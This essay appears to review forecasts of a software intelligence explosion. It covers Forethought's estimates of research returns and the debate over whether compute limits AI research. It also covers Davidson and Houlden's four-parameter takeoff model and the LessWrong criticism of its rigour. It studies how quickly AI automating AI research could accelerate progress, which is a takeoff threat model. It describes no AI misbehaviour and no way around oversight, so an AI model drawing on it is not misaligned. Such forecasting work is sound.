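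This last step also removes a fixed share of r, so the whole calculation consists of multiplying factors together. The upward steps multiply 1.4 by 2.9, and the downward steps multiply the result by about 0.3. These adjustments nearly cancel, so the answer is close to the original measurement even though each group changes it roughly threefold. A 17 per cent error in the overall product is enough to bring r below 1.

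| Change to a single step | Final r |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Capability factor of 1.7, as in the machine-learning experiments | 1.0 |
| Capability factor of 1.5, half the assumed gain | 0.9 |
| Half the gain from post-training | 1.0 |
| No gain from post-training | 0.8 |
| Fixed computing power halves r | 0.8 |
| No cut for fixed hardware scale | 2.1 |
| Limits six orders of magnitude away | 0.9 |
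| Limits sixteen orders of magnitude away | 1.4 |

The distances of six and sixteen are the ends of the range that Forethought itself considers plausible.

Forethought estimates that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of its median of 1.2, and treats every doubling within that range as equally likely. The probability that r exceeds 1 is then 58 per cent. If the correct median were half as high, this probability would fall to 27 per cent, and if it were twice as high, it would rise to 90 per cent.

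The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is probably too narrow. Even before the five adjustments, the image recognition estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way (one standard deviation). If the adjustments are independent, the range implies a typical error of only about 27 per cent in each. That seems too small for the post-training factor, which is close to a pure guess, and for the distance to limits that nobody has come near.

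### Do the adjustments count anything twice?

Two of the cuts to r have the same cause, the end of hardware growth. In principle they cover different losses, one in the number of experiments and the other in the chance to explore new scales. But no dataset separates the two, and the slower OpenAI trend may reflect both. If the factor of 9/16 already covers both losses, the earlier cut is redundant and r is 1.6.

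The upward adjustments may instead make the estimate too high. Adding post-training methods raises the measured output of research, but the estimate still uses the researcher count from image recognition. This causes no error if the workforce behind those methods grew at the same rate. If it grew faster, as is likely for a young field, a factor of 1.45 is too high. Eth and Davidson argue for including post-training because the methods multiply the gains from better training. That justifies counting them in research output, but the growth in research input remains unmeasured.

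The allowance for worsening returns could also lead to double-counting, because the simulation that uses r lowers it again as software approaches its limits. Forethought avoids this by applying the allowance only to progress made before AI fully automates research. In a version of the simulation that includes this earlier period, Forethought removes the allowance and starts from a median r of 1.7.

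### Copies and capabilities in one number

A more basic objection is that using r means treating efficiency and capability as one quantity, although capability is hard to convert into labour. Erdil and colleagues add that an innovation may help with one benchmark but not with a broader one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that in most models AI becomes more numerous, whereas people usually worry about it becoming smarter. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. Ho and Whitfill don't know whether correcting for this would raise or lower r. Greater intelligence might be extremely valuable for research, which would raise r, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower it.

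Eth and Davidson count any software improvement as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. This makes the units consistent, but someone still has to estimate how many copies a given gain in capability is worth. Eth and Davidson also admit that the definition is less clear for the years before AI can do all the research, which are the only years with data.

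Forethought tried to avoid the conversion by calculating r from efficiency alone. Training efficiency can improve up to twice as fast as running efficiency, so Forethought lowered the estimate of r from 1.4 to about 1. It then raised the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that reduce the compute needed to run trained models, such as storing their numbers less precisely. The initial reduction may have been too large, because OpenAI found that the compute needed to run image recognition models halved every 15 months, slightly faster than the compute needed to train them.

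Forethought considers this result broadly consistent with its median of 1.2. However, the check leaves out the cuts for fixed computing power, fixed hardware scale and worsening returns, which would lower r to between 0.3 and 0.6. The main estimate therefore depends on capability gains to stay above 1, and these are the hardest part to convert into copies.

### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill more recently estimated the returns for language models directly. They first repeated Erdil and colleagues' method, using published papers as the measure of research. The central estimate was above 1 and higher than for image recognition or reinforcement learning, but very uncertain. Counting only papers on language also leaves out ideas from other areas. For example, work on image recognition inspired the "residual connections" that help signals pass through the many layers of a language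 model.

They then tried measuring inputs at a single company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill weight computing power at 0.67, based on its share of OpenAI's research budget, so the ratio of output to input is

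1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This calculation leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, and including it would raise the ratio. But outside ideas may be of little use if they fail at the scale of the largest models. The calculation also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, although progress may have accelerated with models trained to reason step by step.

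With computing power fixed, only labour can grow, and it makes up a third of the input, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates by three. This puts them all below 1 and lowers the OpenAI estimate to 0.32. Forethought reduced its own estimate by only a quarter for the same problem. But Ho and Whitfill leave out the gains that Forethought adds for capability and post-training, and multiplying 0.32 by Forethought's factors for these gains gives 0.9.

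The two teams therefore differ mainly in what they include and in how much past progress they attribute to computing power. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing the improvements they find, which could help estimate computing power's contribution. Both calculations also assume that extra labour can keep making up for scarce computing power. If it can't, even a precise estimate of that contribution wouldn't settle the matter.

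## One dataset, two answers on whether computing power limits AI research

Machine-learning researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes computing power. Suppose a company gained millions of AI researchers overnight but no new chips. They could write code faster, catch bugs earlier and choose experiments more carefully, but sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect those gains to run out. In their view, the number of experiments the chips could run would then limit progress, which would slow as ideas got harder to find.

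The strength of this objection depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Economists usually model it with a constant-elasticity production function. In the notation of the law of motion, research input becomes

R = [α·L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)·C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this turns back into R = L^α · C^(1−α). A fixed C puts a ceiling on R only if σ is below 1.

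Suppose labour and computing power both equal 1 today and have equal weight (α = 0.5), and labour then grows 1,000-fold while computing power stays at 1.

- With σ at 0.5, the exponent on each input is −1, so R = 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or just under 2.
- With σ at 1, R is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.
- With σ at 2, the exponent on each input is 0.5, so R = (0.5 × 31.6 + 0.5)², or about 266.

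| Labour multiplied by | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

The economists Whitfill and Wu show that σ also changes the condition for an explosion. When σ is 1, the familiar condition applies, and λα/β must exceed 1. When σ is above 1, α drops out and the condition is that λ/β exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, R levels off at its ceiling, so growth keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers alone would then be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 still allows a burst of progress before R reaches the ceiling, and that burst could be large if the ceiling is high.

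### Estimating σ from what companies bought

In early 2025 the figures in this debate came from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson calculated in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that, with equal weights, that elasticity would limit the speed-up from unlimited AI labour to about sixfold.

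Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence from AI companies instead. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. These years add up to 25 observations, although Whitfill and Wu report 27 for their main regressions.

The method is to see how purchases respond to prices. If computing power halves in price relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will buy twice as much of it per employee when σ is 1. It will buy more than that if the inputs are substitutes (σ above 1) and less if they are complements (σ below 1). The equation is

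ln(C/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

Here w is the wage and p is the price of computing power. Each company has its own constant, to allow for lasting differences in productivity. The four measurements vary in quality:

- Labour is total headcount as estimated by the data firm PitchBook, including staff who do no research.
- Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports.
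- The price of computing power is the rental rate, per unit of computation, of the chips each company was probably using.
- Computing power for research is one third of each company's training compute that year. The fraction comes from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply it to every company and year.

The second version of the equation allows for the growing size of AI models. It replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at or near the scale of its largest models. If T is training compute, that number is C/T, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The equation then gains a term:

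ln(C/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln(T)

The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58 when the inputs are labour and raw computing power, which makes the two strong substitutes. When frontier experiments replace raw computing power, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

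The two answers differ because they rely on prices that moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their computing power per employee by more than the price change alone would explain at a σ of 1. But models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept running these experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them.

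| Data used | σ, raw computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The brackets give standard errors from a Monte Carlo simulation. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but that isn't quite right for the first version, where changing how chip prices are calculated lowers σ to 0.89 and turns substitutes into mild complements. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour would then raise R about 16-fold. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1.

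### Why the data can't settle it

Ordinary sampling error doesn't explain the disagreement. The ranges within two standard errors of the main estimates are about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, which don't overlap. The choice of equation affects the result more than sampling error does, and the data provide little basis for choosing one.

One reason is that chips got cheaper and models got bigger at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers would need periods when one changed and the other didn't. Covering four companies instead of one adds little information, because they all faced much the same market for chips and staff. If relative prices and training compute had a correlation of 0.95, the rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues use would make 27 observations worth fewer than three.

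Prices may also change for reasons unrelated to substitution. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers becoming better at using computing power. This could raise both their wages and the amount of computing power each of them uses, and the regression would count it as substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wage levels to predict what companies paid, but the two estimates still disagreed, at 2.77 and 0.13.

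The measure of research computing power is also a problem. It sets C to a third of T throughout, so the number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the second estimate "badly wrong". Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. That suggests a ratio of research to training of about nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, because it would only change the constant in the equation, but a ratio that drifted over the decade could bias both.

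Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for the second version. Adding training compute to the equation changes the estimate of σ a great deal, which shouldn't happen if the first version were correct. But this test is weak, because C is T divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. That also helps explain why the second version fits so well, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation. Once T cancels out, the estimate depends only on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages were relatively high. They didn't, but a company racing to expand might hire regardless of wages, whatever its σ.

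Even a reliable estimate of σ would apply only to companies near their present mix of inputs. If labour doubles, R rises by 33 per cent with σ at 0.5 and by 46 per cent with σ at 2, so very different values of σ give similar results. If labour grows a thousandfold, R is 133 times larger with σ at 2 than with σ at 0.5. σ may also change over that range. For example, better experimental design might replace a lot of computing power until researchers had eliminated the waste, and almost none afterwards.

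Computing power per employee also rose over the past decade, whereas adding a huge number of AI researchers would make it fall. A large enough fall would return companies to the ratios of earlier years, but with far larger models to improve. The two versions of the equation differ on whether those earlier years are a useful guide.

### Davidson's reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

Davidson had already argued in April 2025 that estimates from other industries are weak evidence about AI research. Those estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies maximum speed-ups of roughly 2 to 100 times with equal weights. But they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would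 be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that doubles its workers but not its machines can't use the extra workers well at first, but managers can reorganise production over time. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the low short-run elasticity might not last long.

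Davidson also estimates σ by working backwards from the ceiling. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given how much they could gain from smaller experiments, better ideas and stopping failed runs early. He considers even a ceiling of 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This range rests more on his judgement of what the answer should be than on evidence, and it also depends on the equal weights. At a σ of 0.83 the ceiling is 32, but it drops to 7.6 if computing power has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI.

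He also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling of software doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, R doubles whatever the value of σ, and the bottleneck disappears. The reply is that researchers need experiments near the frontier, and better algorithms also raise the frontier. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the two effects cancel, so the number of useful experiments stays the same.

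Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer, yet progress hasn't slowed. A commenter on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, pointed out that an individual company could have kept its number of near-frontier experiments constant by expanding its research budget along with its models. Davidson thought companies had expanded their training runs faster than their research budgets, but he wasn't confident.

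Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss important innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations by removing them from language models. It estimates by extrapolation that two innovations that help more at larger scales account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly found that the improvements most valuable at scale take the most computing power to find and validate. But researchers may have favoured such algorithms because they expected more computing power every year. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for different ones.

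By his own rough ranking, Davidson's most important argument is that AI can improve by several routes, some of which don't need experiments that use a lot of computing power. If large experiments aren't possible, scaffolding or better training data might be enough. A shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it blocked every route.

The commenters' objections to the production function were in some ways stronger than Davidson's. One imagined a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher called Bob. A low σ would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers there could work only about four times as fast as Bob, which is absurd, since actual companies already do much better. Davidson replied that the calculation assumes neither chips nor researchers are already the bottleneck. That seems true today, because companies pay high salaries and researchers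 still ask for more chips, but it would be false for Bob's company.

Davidson found the same commenter's historical argument more persuasive. Computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by perhaps three or four. If σ is low, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson accepted this as a reason to raise σ, but said the argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier experiments, which has changed much less.

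Another thought experiment, which applies to both versions, involves a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees are aliens that think ten times more slowly than humans, and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median one. If this company would be ten times slower than OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence for faster and better researchers to stop helping at exactly the current human level. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the frontier version, but noted that defenders of that version could insist that the aliens would have no use for extra chips.

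Overall, Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He expected bottlenecks to matter little until AI labour exceeded the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. His own range for σ suggests they could matter sooner. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies R by 10 if σ is 0.83 and by 32 if σ is 1.

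### Experiments instead of regressions

Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments because they think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data. They propose assigning computing budgets at random, because computing power would look more valuable than it is if the most promising projects got the most chips. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

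Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that AI companies randomise both labour and computing power across teams. Since this would be expensive, they also propose using AI agents as the labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

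In principle, those three answers are enough to calculate λ, α and σ. Doubling both inputs always doubles R, so the third answer gives λ, and the first two then determine α and σ. In practice, managers would have to be implausibly precise. With equal weights and λ at 1, doubling labour increases progress by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. Multiplying labour by ten would make the difference much easier to detect, because progress would be 1.8 times as great if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times as great if σ is 2. A change that large is easier to make with AI agents, which a company can add or remove far more easily than people.

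Nobody appears to have published such a trial. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still listed one as ideal new data and called the 2025 estimates inconclusive. Modellers therefore have to assume a value for σ or leave the problem out, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does.

Some recent studies come close to the trial that Cunningham and colleagues want. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a correlation of 0.55 between the share of a computing budget that AI coding agents used and their scores, across 312 runs that held the agent and model fixed within each comparison. But the agents decided how much to use, so the correlation may arise partly because agents carry on when their search is going well. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, with a fixed budget of 40 hours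 on one chip. Repeating this with different budgets could show how far better judgement makes up for less computing power. The test environment *RSIGym* (2026) already lets experimenters change an AI research agent's budget while holding other conditions fixed. Varying the number of agents as well would bring it closer to the proposed trial.

Results from agents might not carry over to human researchers or to better AI. METR (2026) found that current agents outperform humans on optimisation problems when budgets are small but fall behind when they are large. A short trial would also measure σ before teams had time to reorganise, so it could make the bottleneck look too severe. Testing whether small experiments are a good guide to the largest models requires enough computing power to train such a model, which only a few companies have.

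## The four-parameter model of 2025 and the dispute over its rigour

Davidson returned to the subject in August 2025 with a much smaller model, built with Thomas Houlden. It has four main parameters and covers only AI software, whereas his 2023 model had 66 parameters and simulated the whole economy. The new model starts when AI takes over all AI software research. Eth and Davidson had argued that progress might accelerate from that point, and Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how fast progress would get and how long it would last.

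Their paper for Forethought begins with ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), their name for AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A rough hardware calculation gives a similar increase in labour. A company that can perform 10^21 computations a second could run about a million AI researchers if each needs 10^15 a second, their figure for the human brain. If the company has 1,000 human researchers, that is about 1,000 AI researchers for each human one. The term has since spread, and the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers how they expected ASARA to change the rate of progress.

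The simulation holds computing power constant and allows no pauses for safety checks or legal review. It also assumes that software and computing power each contributed half of recent AI progress. With computing power fixed, three years of overall AI progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

### Four lines of code

The program repeats four steps:

1. Software doubles.
2. The clock moves forward by the current doubling time.
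3. The doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. r falls by a fixed amount, which brings it to zero when software reaches its limits.

The new symbol, p, is the number of doublings in the pace of progress that result from one doubling of parallel research labour. In the law of motion p is λα, and since r is λα/β, the old exponent λα − β becomes p(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1−1/r)). The table shows the effect when p has its median value, 0.3. In the second column r is constant. In the last two r declines, and the other parameters have their median values.

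| Starting r | Change in pace after ten doublings | Time to make three years of AI progress | AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 0.04 | Centuries | About 1 year |
| 1.2 | × 1.4 | 7 months | About 4 years |
| 3.6 | × 4.5 | Under 3 months | Nearly 11 years |

With r at 0.4, an eightfold initial speed-up fades within months. The effect is this strong partly because the simulation counts each year of AI progress as many doublings of software. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. It started from Epoch AI's estimate of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency, shortened this to 6 to allow for post-training methods, and halved it because better training also makes AI more capable. Three years of AI progress therefore equals 24 doublings.

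The fourth step is there because growth never stops in the standard equation. Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can't halt progress in a power-law model, but that this is a by-product of the mathematics and not a discovery about AI. He thinks it particularly likely that one generation of AI needs some minimum time to produce the next. This limit would make progress settle into a very fast exponential before reaching any ceiling on the level of software. Forethought's model includes such a ceiling but no minimum time.

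### Where the ranges came from

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys, itemised guesses and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Image recognition data with five adjustments |
| Distance to limits (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, plus seven guesses |
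| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed values of λ and α |

The distance to limits is equally likely to take any value in its range, while for the other three parameters each doubling within the range is equally likely. The range for p runs from half its median to twice its median.

Forethought had several estimates of the initial speed-up. The averages of 5 and 14 from the survey of five researchers are for overall progress, so Forethought doubled them to get 10 and 28 for software. It also used *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about a year. Researchers guessed for that project that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 per cent, and *AI 2027* combined this guess with other assumptions to get a speed-up of 21. It also estimated speed-ups of 5 for an AI that matches top human coders, which Forethought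 considers roughly comparable to ASARA, and 417 for an AI that matches the best researchers.

The law of motion gives a speed-up of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't cause duplication. Forethought chose a median of 8, which is lower than every estimate except the one for the coder, reasoning that weaker AI would have found the easiest improvements before ASARA arrived.

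The distance to limits is the hardest to estimate. Forethought assumes that training ASARA takes 10^28 FLOP and that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years of learning. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient, or two to six allowing for error. But human learning is not the best possible, so Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it and guesses a factor for each.

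| Improvement on human learning | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3 to 10 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 |

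The first factor has the most support. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, if it takes in one per second. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 fragments of text for each parameter (adjustable number). By that standard the brain gets far too little data, and if it followed the same rule, training could be about 4.5 orders of magnitude more efficient. There is also a rough calculation for differences between people. If doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning adds about 30 IQ points, an extra 100 points is equivalent to about ten times the computation. For some of the other factors, Davidson asked people with relevant expertise to guess and then had the guesses reviewed.

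Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected some double-counting, so it cut the upper end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between ASARA and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

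Cutting only the upper end moved the middle of the range from 13 to 11, which makes very large explosions much less likely in the forecast. If the guesses are independent and every value within each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of about 1.8. The chance that the limits are more than 11 orders of magnitude away is then about 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in Forethought's simulation. Double-counting is a fair reason to lower the guesses, but the size of the cut was also a guess.

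### The results and what they depend on

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year results to about 60 and 20 per cent. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. By a rough calculation, the simulation gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

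The results table also shows how much the initial speed-up matters. Doubling the speed-up halves every duration in the model, so the chance of three years' progress in four months is the same as the chance of three years' progress in twelve months with every speed-up cut to a third. This cut would lower the two one-year results from 57 to 41 per cent and from 18 to 12 per cent. These changes are fairly small, given that estimates of the speed-up ranged from 5 to 28 even without the 417.

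Forethought also concluded that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently, and could be more than 10 times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. The simulation provides no evidence for the last claim, because its limits are never more than 16 years of progress away, so no run can produce 30 years' worth.

The simulation draws p and r independently, although both contain λα. Forethought considers the objection that the simulation should draw p and β instead, since these are more basic. High values of p would then tend to come with high values of r, making accelerations sharper and slowdowns gentler. If β is 0.25, for example, a p of 0.6 gives an r of 2.4, and ten doublings multiply the pace by 11. A p of 0.15 gives an r of 0.6, and ten doublings multiply the pace by 0.5. Drawing p and r independently also allows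 an r of 2.4 with a p of 0.15, which multiplies the pace by only 1.8 over ten doublings, and an r of 0.6 with a p of 0.6, which multiplies it by 0.06.

Forethought defends drawing p and r independently on the grounds that the evidence concerns r, so a higher guess for λα should raise the guess for β too. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't justify drawing p separately from the initial speed-up. If the same law of motion applies, 900 times as much labour multiplies the pace by 900^p, which is about 3, 8 or 59 for the low, median and high values of p. Linking p to the initial speed-up would make the fastest takeoffs more likely, because a high p would then bring both a faster start and, when r is above 1, a sharper acceleration.

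Forethought tested two other versions of the model. In one, AI companies have to use some of their software gains to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. This raised the ten-year result by about two percentage points and hardly changed the three-year result. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before ASARA arrives. The three-year result was 59 per cent, but the ten-year result rose to 32 per cent.

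The second increase is odd, because the paper also warns that earlier AI will use up easy improvements and so reduce ASARA's impact. When a commenter asked about this, Davidson explained that the gradual version drops the main version's allowances for earlier progress, and that this change in his judgements about the inputs had a larger effect than modelling the gradual speed-up. With the parameters unchanged, the gradual version would have given a slower takeoff.

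### Getting the same answers without a simulation

Davidson also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where Lukas Finnveden worked out why the simulation gave roughly 60 and 20 per cent. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and software must advance at least six times as fast as before to produce three years of AI progress in one year. The median speed-up is 8, slightly more than enough, and the median r is 1.2, slightly above the threshold for acceleration. Three years of progress in one year should therefore be somewhat more likely than not. Finnveden found that the limits lowered this probability by only 5 to 10 per cent, because they are at least six years of progress away.

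The initial speed-up matters less for ten years of progress, which requires r to stay high for long enough and the limits to be far enough away. Finnveden removed the limits from the simulation and got a probability of about 60 per cent, close to the chance that r starts above 1. He then restored the limits and set r to 3.6, and again got about 60 per cent, the chance that the limits are more than ten years of progress away. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 36 per cent chance that both conditions hold. When he held r constant until software reached its limits, the simulation gave 33 per cent.

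But progress slows before software reaches its limits, so both conditions need some margin. Finnveden guessed that the limits would need to be at least 11 years away (50 per cent probability) and that r would need to start above 1.5 (about 40 per cent). Multiplying these gives 20 per cent. The calculation shows which assumptions produce the result, but it isn't an independent check, because he chose the margins knowing the answer.

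Davidson agreed with the explanation and added a reason to expect less progress. In his model, if r starts at 4 and the limits are 15 orders of magnitude away, r stays above 1 for the first 11, but he thought it could easily fall below 1 after only a few.

Finnveden also found that the paper had given the product of the seven high guesses as 12 orders of magnitude, when it is 14. Davidson corrected the figure, raised the upper end for improvements beyond human learning from 10 to 16, which allowed for some of the individual guesses being too low, and reran the simulation. The three-year result barely changed. The ten-year result rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in under four months rose from almost zero to about 10 per cent.

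Finnveden's shortcut predicts most of the increase in the ten-year result. The distance to limits now ranges from 6 to 22, so the chance that it exceeds 11 rises from 50 to 69 per cent. Multiplying that by 40 per cent gives about 27 per cent. Davidson called the wider range reasonable, although 16 seemed too high to him, and he did not change the main results.

Finnveden and Davidson also disagreed about how extreme the upper end was. Forethought had noted that the largest documented gain in training efficiency for language models was about two orders of magnitude. Finnveden pointed out that this measures how much less computing power it takes to match an old model, whereas the limits concern how much better a model could get with the same computing power. He added that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson accepted the first point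 but replied to the second that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, while his estimate starts from the human brain.

### The charge of false rigour

Another commenter on LessWrong objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The commenter asked, for example, why better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, given that known physical limits barely constrain the number.

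Davidson replied that the model is only four lines long, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate each input from several angles. He agreed that the factor of 3 to 30 was especially ungrounded. A reviewer had pointed out that Davidson's list might be missing fundamental improvements, and leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. He also accepted that his range for the limits was too narrow and that he should have given very large explosions more probability. But he didn't see this as a flaw in the model, because people really are this uncertain about the limits and a good model should include that uncertainty in its forecast.

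The critic answered that the equations were simple but choosing the numbers was not. The paper ran to 40 pages, with a Monte Carlo simulation and models from economics, yet some of its most important inputs were guesses, including guesses by five employees of AI companies. Readers might mistake the formality for evidence, especially since Davidson had announced that the paper evaluated "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be. The critic appreciated the paper's caveats but expected that many people, including some with important decisions to make, would not read it closely.

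Davidson asked whether the critic thought the detail made the predictions worse or only made them look too reliable. The critic mainly made the second complaint, but both came up in the discussion, and they need different answers.

### Does the detail make the forecast worse?

There is no serious risk that the model's extra detail makes its forecasts worse by fitting noise, because Davidson and Houlden estimated each parameter separately rather than adjusting all four to match a set of past takeoffs. Finnveden's shortcut also shows that there are no complicated interactions hidden in the simulation. The critic never named any evidence that Davidson should have left out to improve the predictions.

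Some commenters thought the model had too little detail, and one wanted it at least to separate efficiency from quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has since shown why the distinction could matter. In its model, the weaker of the two eventually determines whether an explosion happens. In Forethought's model, rapid gains in one can make up for slow gains in the other, because both count as doublings of software.

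Another commenter noted that recent progress had relied on a huge stock of existing text, which AI researchers can't discover a second time. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

Explicit numbers also made mistakes easier to find. Finnveden could catch the error in the limits only because Davidson had written out the factors. In another exchange, Davidson checked how much capability gains speed up research. His median parameters imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research 4 times as fast, but a calculation from other people's estimates gave only 1.5. A commenter noticed that he had used the wrong survey figure, and correcting it raised the result to 2.2. If 2.2 were right, a doubling of training efficiency would be worth about 1.1 doublings of software instead of 2, and the median r would fall to about 0.7. The calculation probably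 understates the effect, since it counts some gains as extra copies and faster thinking, but it is a reason to be cautious about one of the largest adjustments to r.

Breaking a question into parts can still distort the answer. The five surveyed researchers estimated a speed-up nearly three times as large when they considered each source separately as when they guessed the total. They had the same evidence both times, so the difference must come from the method. The same distortion could have affected the estimate of the limits, for which Forethought multiplied seven guesses together and then reduced the result because it looked too high.

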